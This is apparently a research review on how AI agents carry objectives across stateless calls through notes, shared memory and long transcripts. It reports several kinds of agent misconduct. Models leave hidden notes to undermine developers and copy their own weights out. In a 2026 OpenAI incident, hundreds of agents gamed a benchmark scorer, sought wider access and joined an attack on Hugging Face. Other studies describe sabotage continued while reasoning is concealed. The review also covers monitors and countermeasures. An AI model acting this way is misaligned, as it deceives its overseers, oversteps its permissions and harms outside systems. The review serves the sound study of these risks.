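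When this kind of learning happens across stateless calls, a later call receives the conclusion but may not receive the reasoning behind it. Every call uses the same weights, so a call that starts fresh might reject a conclusion that made sense only at the end of one long and unusual conversation. It might also accept the conclusion on trust because it appears in the agent's own notes. Herd proposes testing this with agents that have a simple memory and form beliefs in text-based virtual environments.

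His evidence in 2025 was thin, as he acknowledged. He mentioned reports of ChatGPT conversations in which the model claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive. Some people suspected that ChatGPT's memory feature played a part, since the model could store text without a direct request from the user. He hadn't studied the reports closely or reproduced the behavior. He also knew of no agent that directed its own long-term memory in the way he had in mind, and he thought agents weren't yet competent enough to do it. That part of his argument is now out of date, because agents in 2026 do keep their own notes, though they still manage them unevenly.

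Herd thinks it would be hard to prevent the harmful kind of learning without losing the useful kind. Anyone who inspects the notes would also have trouble telling the two apart. Someone who searches a file for goals would find "maintain administrator access", but could easily miss "AI systems count as people", which looks like a statement of fact. Herd also suggests that an agent that reflects on its beliefs and values might make them more coherent over time, a process he calls value crystallization. He leaves open whether this would make the agent safer or more dangerous.

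### Mallen's account of spread through shared memory

Herd's argument can apply to one agent with its own notes. When many instances of a model read and write the same memory, an objective can also spread between them. *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, a May 2025 Redwood Research post by Alex Mallen, describes how this can happen. "Memetic" refers to ideas that spread by copying.

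In Mallen's example, a model at an AI company sometimes objects to how the company treats AI systems. It usually acts on this objection only in small, immediate ways, but occasionally it writes a striking note in a memory that people can't read, to make later instances care more about the matter. Over many rounds, the concern could grow into a lasting value strong enough to motivate taking power over the company, for example by secretly corrupting the data used to train future models. Mallen allows that the original objection might be justified.

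Shared memory can make a rare tendency common, because many sessions can read the same note. Suppose 50 sessions read a note before it disappears, and each writes a new version of it with probability p. The note then has 50p successors on average. If p is 0.01, that is half a successor per note, and the idea tends to die out. If p is 0.04, it is two, and the number of notes doubles every round.

Mallen argues that values concerned with long-term influence have an advantage in this process because they give an instance a reason to write notes that influence later instances. In the example, these values raise p. An objective that ends with the task gives an instance no reason to write such notes.

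A company could test the model thoroughly before release and still miss the problem, since the tendency would be rare or absent at that point. Testers could fill a memory with invented notes, but they couldn't easily reproduce a chain of thousands of sessions in which each one chose what to keep from the last. Mallen therefore recommends measures during use:

- Ask the model whether the memory shows signs of such spread, and do so before the idea has become common enough that the model might not cooperate.
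- Repeat the safety tests periodically, which costs time that testers may need for the next model.
- Have a copy of the model without access to the memory monitor the copies that use it. The monitor may miss some bad actions because it lacks their context.
- Divide the memory into separate banks, delete it from time to time, or run some instances without it.

He also recommends keeping memories in readable text, although he warns that such text can carry hidden messages. Several of these measures restore some statelessness to the system. Deleting a shared memory works because the original model is still available unchanged.

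One reply to Mallen's post argues that the danger is smaller than he suggests. Some notes get copied more than others, much as reinforcement learning strengthens behaviours that earn reward. But according to the reply, selection among notes is likely to be weaker and more benign, because the weights stay fixed and it is hard to find any text that would make a current model pursue hidden aims consistently. If training hasn't already produced a model that seeks power, a few rounds of note-writing probably won't either. On this view, notes are most likely to spread faults that developers already see in training, such as sloppy work and cheating on tests.

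The reply also points to a trade-off between how long an objective lasts and how strongly selection can favour it. A note that succeeds only by escaping a review six months later can go through just two rounds of selection a year. Notes that succeed within an hour can go through thousands, so they should outcompete the slower ones.

In the exchange that followed, the other side answered that deployment differs from training because the work continues. An instance in training can affect almost nothing after its episode ends, but one working on a real project has a reason to care what later instances do with it. The reply's author agreed that thinking about long-term consequences is more natural in deployment, but still expected text notes to stay fairly benign. That prediction covers only text memories, and it applies less if a developer works hard against scheming (pretending to cooperate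 while pursuing hidden aims) in training and then ignores it in deployment.

The reply seems right about readable notes and the models of the time, but it depends on the weights pulling each new call back towards ordinary behaviour. If the weights already make the model tend to cheat when a task looks impossible, methods of cheating could spread very quickly through shared notes.

### Notes to later instances

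In May 2025 Mallen described the risk as speculative and knew of no clear examples. The closest evidence at the time came from Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested an early version of Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), a safety report on the model, Apollo reported that the model had in some cases left hidden notes to future instances of itself in an effort to undermine its developers' intentions. Apollo added that these attempts would probably not have worked in practice.

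Most of those tests used instructions to pursue some goal "at any cost", and none used a typical prompt asking for a helpful and honest assistant. The early version also had a severe tendency to obey harmful instructions, which Anthropic believes explains most of the results. Anthropic had no results from the same tests on the final model, but judged from similar scenarios that it behaved roughly like other models. So in most of these cases, the tester probably supplied the goal and the model chose the note as a means of pursuing it. Apollo's summary doesn't describe any later instance that read a note and acted on it.

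Anthropic separately tested whether a model would pursue an objective it read in its notes. In a fictional scenario, the standing instructions told the model that it had already copied its weights out of Anthropic's servers, that a progress file described its earlier efforts, and that it should continue. In the example Anthropic gives, Claude Opus 4 opened the file and followed it without questioning whether it should. Anthropic suggests that the model was deferring too much to its user, supposedly a past instance of itself. Ordinary training hadn't penalised this behaviour much, and it largely remained in the final model, although that model generally avoided starting such attempts on its own.

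This is useful evidence about the "obey" step, but the standing instructions contained the same order as the file, so the test can't show whether the agent would have obeyed the notes alone. Repeating the test with the order only in the file could show this.

A third scenario comes closer to a self-chosen objective. The model found evidence that its developers were about to retrain it for a mercenary group's weapons work, and sent a copy of its weights to an outside organisation. It then wrote a log explaining the decision, having already described the log as documentation for future instances. Nobody had explicitly assigned that objective, but the situation was extreme and Anthropic saw such behaviour only a few times. The log also explained only a past action and contained no instructions for later instances.

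Anthropic found no coherent hidden goals in the final model. When asked about its goals, the model usually named harmless ones and occasionally stated others that it seemed to invent on the spot. An agent with a notes file could record an invented goal and read it back the next day.

### Instruction files that agents edit

Some agents in 2026 can write to files that their harness loads at the start of every session. An objective in such a file skips the retrieval step, and it isn't paraphrased if the harness loads the file word for word. If a line in the file survives each handoff with probability 0.995, it has about a 90% chance of surviving 20, which is a better chance than two ordinary copies have with constant restoring. The location also affects the "obey" step, because models learn to treat standing instructions as orders, and a line the agent added yesterday may look the same as one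 the user wrote.

In an example from ordinary use, Meiklejohn's file of saved lessons persisted after each session but had little influence on what Claude did. The objective was also the user's.

The two personal assistants that stored unaccepted proposals as confirmed facts are more relevant, since such an error could lead an agent to treat its own idea as an assigned goal without any intent to deceive. But the audit examined what the assistants had stored, not how often a stored proposal later changed an action. A harness could reduce the problem by letting agents add facts to their notes but requiring a person to approve changes to the instruction file.

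### The message board of July 2026

The strongest evidence that agents can carry an objective through shared text comes from an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, when the company launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work separately, but some began leaving messages for each other on an internal server. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the resulting message board and some 1,300 transcripts with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board, which had gathered more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

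The board served as a shared memory for the agents. Its founder concluded that its task was impossible. About ten hours after the board was founded, a second agent with the same task and a much larger remaining budget introduced itself. The founder posted a compressed file of its notes. The second agent read them, called the founder its predecessor, and skipped an inspection that the notes recorded as done. It later organised hundreds of agents. In a random sample of 30 transcripts, METR found that 9 belonged to agents that had received work traceable to the second agent.

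The board also protected information from loss. When a technical reset returned an agent to an earlier state, its messages stayed on the board, and agents began to save backups of their notes there. In one team, a shared file disappeared and the agent responsible for it didn't answer. Another agent announced a countdown to give others time to object, then restored the file from its own copy. METR describes a similar exchange in which two agents each offered to watch over the other's file in case of a crash. The survival model assumes that a missing copy is restored at every handoff, and these agents were deliberately working to preserve and restore copies.

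Messages from other agents clearly influenced decisions. One agent, under pressure to risk its own task for an experiment, reasoned, "We should obey collective." Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it. At least one read the board, recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out. An OpenAI researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which may explain some of this obedience.

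The main objective came from the task. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be solved in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. METR's analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour found that 97 were interested in the scorer, while 25 had a direct assignment from another agent. AI agents did this classification, and METR didn't have time to check it carefully. The assigned tasks didn't include cheating, the instructions ruled it out, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the actions misaligned with the tasks' goals. But the agents cheated in pursuit of the assigned objective and hadn't adopted an unrelated one.

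Helping the group is closer to an objective the agents chose themselves. Some agents gave up their remaining chance of success, or took large risks with it, so that others could learn something. The analysis found a wish to help peers or the collective in 21 of the 100 agents. Some agents noted that the work wouldn't benefit their own task and did it anyway.

Some of these agents arranged for information to reach the board after their own runs had ended, when only others could use it. Under the definition of a long-term goal used here, that counts as steering towards an outcome beyond the run, though only by hours or days. The tendency is harder to call stable, because all of these agents were in much the same situation. METR doesn't describe any aim that extended past the evaluation, for example into the following year.

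The messages also had an effect only when active agents read them. Early on 12 July, a large group of agents stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators of the attack. The messages remained, but activity fell sharply, partly because the attack hadn't produced anything useful about the scorer. Later, after the period METR examined, new agents found the board and adopted from its text a method of signing messages that earlier agents had introduced to prevent impersonation.

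OpenAI wiped an earlier board on 6 July, when it replaced the server, but by the evening of 8 July agents in new runs were leaving each other messages again. The founder of the main board didn't know that any other existed, so these agents can't have been following the erased notes. More plausibly, the same models found the same solution again in similar circumstances. OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had tended to create improvised boards since at least May, and *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) dates the origins to 7 May, when OpenAI was testing an unreleased model. The wipe removed the messages but not the tendency to write them, which was probably in the weights.

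The incident fits one prediction in the reply to Mallen well, since the behavior that spread was cheating, a fault developers already knew from training. It fits the reassuring part of the reply less well, because METR's analysis found a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials in 66 of the 100 agents, so a narrow wish to pass a test led many of them to seek wider access. Nearly all the agents involved were copies of a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and a different model might have done much less with the same board.

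The board's contents were text on OpenAI's own server, but people still didn't stop the agents in time. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security alert on 27 June led staff to agents using an improvised board, and the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. After the attack, investigators had to use AI agents to read most of the material. METR estimates that this took about $400,000 of computing credit over six days, and warns that the AI readers made mistakes it may not have caught.

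The agents on the board didn't warn anyone either. A search of the transcripts found three to six in which an agent considered alerting people, and none in which it tried. However, nobody had asked them. Mallen suggests asking the model directly and using a monitor that has never read the shared memory, which would have been a different test.

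## How a long transcript shifts or fixes an agent's goal

The agents on OpenAI's message board took advice and orders from each other. When an agent works alone, nearly all of its input by the two-hundredth call of an ordinary run is its own earlier output and tool results.

As the transcript grows, the instruction that set the agent's goal becomes a smaller part of what the model re-reads at each call, so it may lose influence and leave the agent easier to push off course. The agent's earlier actions also form a pattern, and language models are very good at continuing patterns. The pattern helps hold the agent to its goal if those early actions served it, but can otherwise keep the agent off course even though the transcript still contains the exact instruction.

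### Three reasons to do the same again

Suppose the agent moving a company's records has copied 40 tables without checking the copies, and then does the same with the forty-first. It may be imitating its transcript, which contains 40 examples of unchecked copying. It may be keeping to a commitment, because it told the manager at the third table that checks were unnecessary. Or it may have learned at the tenth table that the new database verifies every copy automatically, and is sensibly relying on that.

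New evidence should affect these cases differently. If a tool result shows that automatic verification is off, an agent that was relying on verification should start checking. An imitating agent would probably carry on, and an agent defending its earlier statement might explain the result away. Most experiments on long transcripts record only what the agent does next, so they can't fully distinguish the three explanations, although a few come close.

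### A fund manager under pressure

Goal drift is movement away from the assigned goal during a run. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it by putting language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The agent had standing instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The two goals called for different stocks, so each purchase showed which the agent was following. Each step was one quarter of trading, in which the agent received new prices and used tools to buy and sell.

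The user messages put pressure on the agent's goal, but none told the agent to change it. They included news articles about the fund's struggles or its rivals' success, emails from stakeholders and employees complaining about the fund's direction, and unrelated technical questions that served as distractions. Once the agent had bought the wrong stocks, further articles praised the new strategy. The messages worked best when they appealed to the values that developers train into models, for example by arguing that higher profits would help pension funds.

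Arike and colleagues scored drift by comparing each run with a baseline run without pressure:

drift through action = φ_baseline − φ_pressure

Here φ is the share of available money that the agent put into stocks that served its assigned goal, and a negative result counts as zero. An agent that invested 80% of its money correctly in the baseline and 60% under pressure would score 0.2. A second score measured drift through inaction, meaning the agent's failure to sell the wrong stocks it already held.

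All four models drifted when the instructions merely stated the goal. The scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was to make profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the stronger models, scored above 0.9 with the profit goal. But drift nearly disappeared when the instructions added that profit was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore emissions completely. The weaker wording may have let the models treat emissions as something a good fund manager would also care about, in which case some of the drift came from how they interpreted the goal.

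In a harder version, the instructions set reducing emissions as the agent's real goal but told it to pursue profits until the fund reached a certain size, and then switch. Drift increased with the length of the first phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch in 240 runs, some with a first phase of 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. Across the models, drift through inaction was larger than drift through action, so the agents were better at starting to buy the right stocks than at selling the old ones.

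### Distance or pattern?

Longer first phases produced more drift, possibly because the instruction was further back in the transcript or because the transcript contained more examples of profit-seeking. To try to separate these explanations, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. With one exception, drift was much lower than in the original experiment, so distance from the instruction can't explain most of the original drift.

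Arike and colleagues then restored the user messages but replaced everything the agent had done in the first phase with a random string of characters. An agent that imitated this record would output more nonsense and fail to call its tools, which counts as maximum drift. Drift scores rose with the number of nonsense replies in the record, and the models that had drifted most in the original experiment tended to do worst. Most of these correlations weren't statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the result suggestive. This kind of drift is also unusual, because an agent that outputs random characters isn't pursuing profits or any other goal.

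Mistakes are a more natural case. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models the plan and knowledge they needed for a long task, to test execution alone. The models were more likely to make a mistake when the context contained their own earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. Making the models larger didn't reduce it, but letting them think before answering did.

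Suppose an agent has a constant 1% chance of error at each step, so that it makes one mistake in 100 steps on average. If its first mistake raised the chance to 5% for the rest of the run, the average would be about 2.5. Some later mistakes could come from reliance, as when an agent builds on a wrong intermediate result. But mistakes as such are of no use to any agent, so self-conditioning is good evidence that a record can prolong behaviour that serves no goal.

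Imitating its own past actions can also help an agent keep to its goal. In the version with pressure alone, an agent could do so by repeating what it did in its first few quarters. Arike and colleagues think this helps to explain why a strongly worded instruction was enough in that version. Such an instruction wasn't enough when the agent had to act differently from before.

### Taking over a drifting transcript

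The models in that study are now old. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the simulation with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, and with GPT-4o mini for comparison. They changed the score so that an agent could recover from drift:

drift at step t = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in right stocks − money in wrong stocks) / total budget

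When the agent has invested the whole budget, the score is the share in the wrong stocks. Every model except GPT-4o mini scored zero, apart from minor fluctuations, over 30 steps of pressure to cut emissions.

Menon and colleagues then took one 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and gave the transcript to each of the other models, which continued for ten more steps. The instructions were still to maximise profits. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not drifted on their own, mostly moved further from the goal. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

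The result also depended on wording. GPT-5-mini recovered reliably only with explicit instructions that the whole budget, including stocks the fund already held, had to serve the goal. In a version where GPT-4o mini first spent 32 steps on a temporary emissions goal, most of the models that took over invested new money correctly but kept the old environmental stocks. Menon and colleagues count keeping those stocks as drift, though it looks more like inertia than a commitment to cutting emissions.

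In another test, each model continued its own transcript. After the model had pursued profits for 15 steps, Menon and colleagues edited the standing instructions, without announcing the change, to say that the goal was to cut emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently failed to switch, while Sonnet with reasoning usually succeeded. Some of these failures could have occurred because the models relied on their past work, since 15 steps of pursuing profits are fair evidence of what the job was.

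How well a model followed its standing instructions didn't predict how well it resisted drift. When a user message openly contradicted those instructions, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the instructions in every run. Qwen3-235B followed them the next most often, yet it was among the models that inherited drift most readily.

Menon and colleagues also built a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while messages urged it to treat the sickest first. Most models given a drifting transcript in this setting recovered, and only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably after the pressure test. This may be because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. The stock-trading takeover used only one drifting transcript, so the models' ranking could also change with a different transcript.

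### Does drift level off?

One might expect drift to grow without limit as a conversation gets longer. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that it settles at a stable level. They compare the probabilities a model gives to its next tokens with those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, that reads the same conversation and the original goal. The gap at turn t is D_t, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they match. Their recurrence is

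D_{t+1} = D_t + g_t(D_t) + η_t − δ_t

g_t is the systematic push up or down at the current level of drift, η_t is bounded random noise, and δ_t is the effect of a correction such as a reminder. If g_t is negative when drift is high and positive when drift is low, drift fluctuates around a level where the pushes balance.

A simpler model with only two states shows why this matters. Suppose an agent leaves its goal with probability 0.02 at each step, and an agent that has left returns with probability 0.08. If x_t is the share of runs that are off-goal at step t, then

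x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.02(1 − x_t) − 0.08x_t

If an agent has a 0.02 chance of leaving its goal at each step and a 0.08 chance of returning once it has left, about 20% of steps are off-goal in the long run (0.02/(0.02 + 0.08)). If agents never returned, about 87% of runs would have left the goal by step 100 (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). A reminder that raised the chance of returning to 0.18 would halve the long-run share of off-goal steps to 10%.

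Dongre and colleagues tested small and medium-sized open models in two settings. In one, a model rewrote a passage for eight turns under fixed rules, such as keeping a formal tone, while new requests increasingly conflicted with those rules. In the other, models played customers with fixed goals in simulated service conversations. Drift stayed within a fairly narrow range in both settings. Reminders at the fourth and seventh turns of the service conversations lowered the average divergence by 6–12% and raised another model's ratings of the customers' behaviour from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5.

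The evidence for a force that pulls models back is weaker. Dongre and colleagues found that high divergence at one turn tended to precede a fall at the next, but independent random scatter would produce the same pattern, just as a six on a die is usually followed by a lower roll. Most of their fitted slopes are close to −1, the value such scatter would give. Reminders raised the estimated stable level for Llama 3.1 70B from 14.8 to 15.7, although they lowered it for the other two models in that analysis. GPT-4.1 reads the same conversation, so drift that affected both models equally wouldn't show up in D_t.

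The two-state model helps reconcile these results with inherited drift, because thirty steps of pressure mainly test how often an agent leaves its goal, while taking over an off-goal transcript tests whether it returns. With the probabilities above, an agent that inherited such a transcript would still be off-goal ten steps later about 48% of the time. If the probabilities of leaving and returning were both 0.001 per step, an agent would have a 74% chance of completing ten 30-step runs without leaving its goal, but would spend half of a sufficiently long run off-goal.

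In real runs, the probabilities probably don't stay fixed. If off-goal actions form a pattern in the transcript, an agent should become less likely to return to its goal the longer it has been away. Consistent with this, Menon and colleagues found that most models drifted more after 32 steps of a temporary goal than after 16. Conversations of eight or ten turns are too short to show whether drift levels off in a run of several hundred calls.

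### Standing by an earlier answer

A model's tendency to stay consistent with a commitment it has stated is harder to isolate. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They started with 1,527 harmless choices, such as a wildflower garden or a manicured lawn, and kept those where a model gave the same answer to seven differently worded versions. Then they inserted a fabricated earlier reply in which the model chose the other option, and had the user ask for one final answer.

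Claude Opus 4.5 went back to its usual choice in about a third of these cases and kept the planted one in the rest. It seldom recognised that it hadn't written the planted reply, even when asked. In the garden example, it switched back to wildflowers but treated the planted answer as its own, explaining that its first answer "leaned toward what's conventionally valued".

The planted reply also contained arguments, so some of the agreement may come from persuasion. Putting the same arguments in the user's message would show how much of the effect depends on the model appearing to have made them itself. The strength of the model's own preference also mattered, since Opus 4.5 resisted more often on questions it had already answered more consistently. In a related test, Wang and colleagues planted unfinished reasoning instead of a reply, and resistance rose from 49% on the harmless choices to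 87% on questions about ethics and power-seeking. An earlier commitment therefore seems to have the most influence where training has left the model without a firm view.

That could include most of the small decisions the records agent makes during a migration. Training probably did not strongly dispose the model either to count old drafts as records or to exclude them, so its choice at the third table may determine how it treats drafts for the rest of the run.

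### Continuing misconduct

A misalignment-continuation test examines what a model does when given a transcript in which it has apparently begun to do something seriously wrong. Wang and colleagues used 500 synthetic transcripts of agents that copied model weights without permission, sabotaged research or accessed data they weren't supposed to have. The researchers cut off each transcript shortly before another bad action and asked for a single response.

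GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misconduct in about 94% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in about 92%, compared with 76% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. But most models acknowledged the earlier misconduct in fewer than 10% of cases. Opus 4.5 acknowledged it most often, in about 48%, and Haiku 4.5 did so in 38%. Haiku 4.5 must therefore have stopped the misconduct without acknowledging it in at least half the cases.

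That silence leaves the record in place for the next call. If each later call had an independent 8% chance of resuming the misconduct, the chance that at least one of 20 calls resumed it would be about 81%. The real chance is probably lower, because each clean response also becomes part of the pattern. An explicit correction would presumably help more, because later calls could read it.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a similar test on newer models in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*. The models acted as agents working as researchers inside an AI company, and none of the four sabotaged the research unprompted. When the transcript already contained the start of a sabotage attempt, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it in 7% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 3% and Claude Opus 4.7 in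 none.

Mythos Preview also tended to hide what it was doing. When it continued sabotage that the earlier reasoning had discussed, its reasoning and its visible output disagreed 65% of the time, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI doesn't know why. A model that conceals its actions has to adjust somewhat to its audience, so concealment is harder to explain as repetition of the last few actions, although the model could have picked up the role of a saboteur from the transcript.

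These rates could be too low if models behave well because they recognise that the history is fake. They might behave differently with a record they believe is their own. When Wang and colleagues asked Opus 4.5 about the misaligned transcripts, it disowned 88% of them. It might also disown genuine examples of its misconduct, but they had none to test. When prompted, all the models that UK AISI tested could also tell its scenarios from real use.

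### Whether the transcript creates a goal

In each of these experiments, the competing objective was already in the text, whether from stakeholders' emails, a temporary instruction, another agent's trades or a planted plan. No agent developed a goal that its input didn't contain, so the experiments don't show that a long transcript can create one.

A transcript might still lead an agent to treat a means as an end, which Arike and colleagues call intrinsification. They tested for early signs of it by giving agents a temporary goal of making a profit. In the hardest version of the test, GPT-4o mini kept buying profitable stocks and, in most runs, named something like profit when asked for its goal. This is some evidence of a new goal, but the model could have inferred its answer from the record of its own actions, as an outsider would.

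A better test would be to wait until an agent had drifted into buying low-emission stocks, then withdraw those stocks and offer it an unfamiliar way to cut emissions, such as a shareholder vote to close a power plant. If the agent took that option against its instructions, it would be pursuing lower emissions rather than just continuing its earlier trades. Until someone runs such a test, the simpler explanation for most of the results is that the agents were continuing their earlier behaviour. None of the measured drift concerned outcomes after the simulation, so it doesn't amount to a long-term goal.

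Prolonged behaviour can still do a lot of harm. A model that starts something dangerous in one call out of 10,000 might continue it for the next 50 calls because the first step is in the record.

A context reset removes the accumulated examples, the earlier commitments and the messages that applied the pressure. In the closest test, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with filler, and drift fell sharply. But a tendency in the weights would return with the first new call. A reset also leaves the outside world unchanged, so the fund would still own the wrong stocks, and a handoff from a drifting agent might describe holding them as the strategy.

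Resets also discard useful records. A long history of correct work can keep an agent working toward its goal, and a model can acknowledge earlier misconduct only if it can see a record of it. If the records agent had copied confidential files to the wrong server but saw only "backups complete" after a reset, it would have no reason to tell anyone.

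## Planning inside a single call

Before acting on the transcript it receives, a model can use its reasoning text, which can run to thousands of tokens, to form a plan, compare it with another and revise it. This all happens within one call, so statelessness doesn't prevent it. As models have become better at this kind of planning, developers have been able to remove some of the structure that harnesses used to provide. But most plans an agent makes in one call take many more calls to carry out.

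### Thinking before acting

Suppose the agent moving a company's records has 60 tables to copy and must choose an order. In its reasoning, it first plans to start with the largest tables because they take longest. It then notices that every invoice refers to a customer, so the new database would reject invoices copied before their customers. It drops the first plan, sorts the tables by dependency, and requests a tool call to copy the customer table. If it had started copying immediately, it would have learned about the problem from an error message.

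Writing the steps down also allows longer chains of reasoning than the model could complete silently. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, explain why. A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and information moves only upwards through the stack. A result from the top can get back to the bottom only if the model outputs a token, which then enters the stack as new input. If the stack has L layers and the model writes n tokens of reasoning, the longest possible chain of dependent steps is

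silent reasoning: L steps

written reasoning: about n × L steps

A model with 80 layers can take at most 80 sequential steps to produce one token, and at most 400,000 to produce 5,000 tokens. Many of these steps will be trivial, but any long deliberation has to pass through the text the model writes.

In the basic agent loop, a call ends when the model requests a tool. In the call where the model worked out the order for copying 60 tables, it therefore requested only the first copy. The other 59 have to be requested in later calls, and whether those calls include the plan depends on whether the loop keeps the earlier reasoning and passes it on.

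| What happens to the reasoning | What the next call receives | Who can check the plan later |
|---|---|---|
| Kept as readable text | The plan, the rejected alternative and the reason for rejecting it | Anyone with the transcript |
| Kept in encrypted form | The same | The provider |
| Summarized at compaction | Probably the chosen order, perhaps without the reason | Anyone who can read the summary |
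| Discarded | The request to copy the customer table, and its result | Nobody, unless someone kept a log |

Discarding the reasoning does little harm when the next call can repeat it. The table structure hasn't changed, so a new call would probably arrive at the same order. The risk is greater when the choice between plans was close. If the first call planned to leave former customers until last, and the second call had no record of that plan, it might start on them immediately. The run would then mix two plans that were each sensible on their own.

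### A harness that lost its parts

Anthropic's March 2026 post describing context anxiety also covers the use of a harness with three models. According to Harness Guide's *Anthropic*, an outside summary, the post's author is Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic Labs.

| Model | What the harness supplied | What Rajasekaran had removed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | A feature list, one feature at a time, context resets | |
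| Claude Opus 4.5 | A planner, work in sprints, an evaluator after each sprint | Context resets |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | A planner, an evaluator at the end of the build | Sprints as well |

Context anxiety, Sonnet 4.5's tendency to wrap up work early near its context limit, is a fault in planning. The harness could continue the work after the context window filled, so the model had no need to stop early. Resets helped because each new session started far from the limit. The tendency was largely gone in Opus 4.5, so Rajasekaran could drop the resets.

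He divided the work between three agents. The planner turned a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, but left out detailed technical decisions, because a mistake in them would spread through everything built on them. The generator wrote the code in sprints, one feature at a time. The evaluator opened the application in a browser, clicked through it as a user would and failed any sprint that fell below a set standard. Before each sprint, the generator and evaluator exchanged files until they agreed on what would count as finished.

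Rajasekaran compared this harness with a single agent by asking each for a program to make retro video games. The planner expanded the request into 16 features over ten sprints, and the agreement for the third sprint alone contained 27 criteria. The resulting game was playable but had some minor flaws. The single agent's editor looked plausible, but characters in the game didn't respond to the controls. The full harness cost more than 20 times as much, and First AI Movers' *Harness Design Is Becoming the Real Moat in AI Agents* reports that its run took six hours.

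Rajasekaran tried to simplify the harness because it was bulky, slow and expensive. His first attempt removed so much that the results got worse and he couldn't tell which parts had mattered, so he then removed one component at a time. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 during this work, which gave him another reason to simplify. Without sprints, Opus 4.6 worked coherently for more than two hours on a browser-based music production program. The whole run took about four hours and cost $124.

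The planner still helped, because without it the generator started building straight away and produced an application with fewer features. A model that can plan well doesn't always do so unprompted. The evaluator also still found serious gaps. In the music program, users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and the record button changed state without recording anything.

A separate evaluator was useful mainly because agents tended to praise their own work. But Claude was a poor evaluator at first: it would find a real problem, reason that it was minor, and approve the work. Rajasekaran had to read its logs and revise its instructions several times before he found its judgments reasonable, so some of the harness's success came from his taste.

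This is one engineer's account of a few runs, not a controlled trial. The model changed at about the same time as the harness, and the main demonstrations used different applications, so we can't tell from them whether Opus 4.5 would also have managed without sprints. The account is still fairly convincing about the direction of change, partly because Rajasekaran kept the parts that continued to help and described what went wrong without them.

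The two-hour build also involved many calls. Opus 4.6 took over dividing the work into pieces, but results still had to pass from one call to the next through the specification, the code and the transcript.

### Plans that never become text

Some planning happens without written reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability researchers reported in 2025 that Claude chooses a rhyme before it writes the line that ends with it. A July 2026 Anthropic paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tests this with a new method for reading activations.

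For each layer ℓ, the researchers compute

J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

where h(ℓ, t) is the vector of activations at layer ℓ for token t. The average covers 1,000 prompts and all positions t′ from t onwards. J_ℓ estimates how a small change in a layer's activations would affect what the model outputs now or later in the text. The researchers can use it to list the words that a given set of activations makes the model more likely to say, even if it never says them.

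Researchers gave Claude the line "The soldier marched into the night" and asked for a second line that rhymed. At the start of that second line, they found an internal pattern for "fight", and Claude wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When they replaced that pattern with the one for "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead. The word before the rhyme also changed, from "coming" to "morning", so the planned ending had influenced the words leading up to it.

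Other tests involved facts. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify a spider without naming it. Replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar prompts, these replacements produced the intended answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In an arithmetic problem, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 became prominent in that order from lower to higher layers.

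These patterns seem to be necessary for silent reasoning. Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that when researchers removed the most active patterns, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts. But its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero, and it wrote rhyming poetry worse than a much smaller model.

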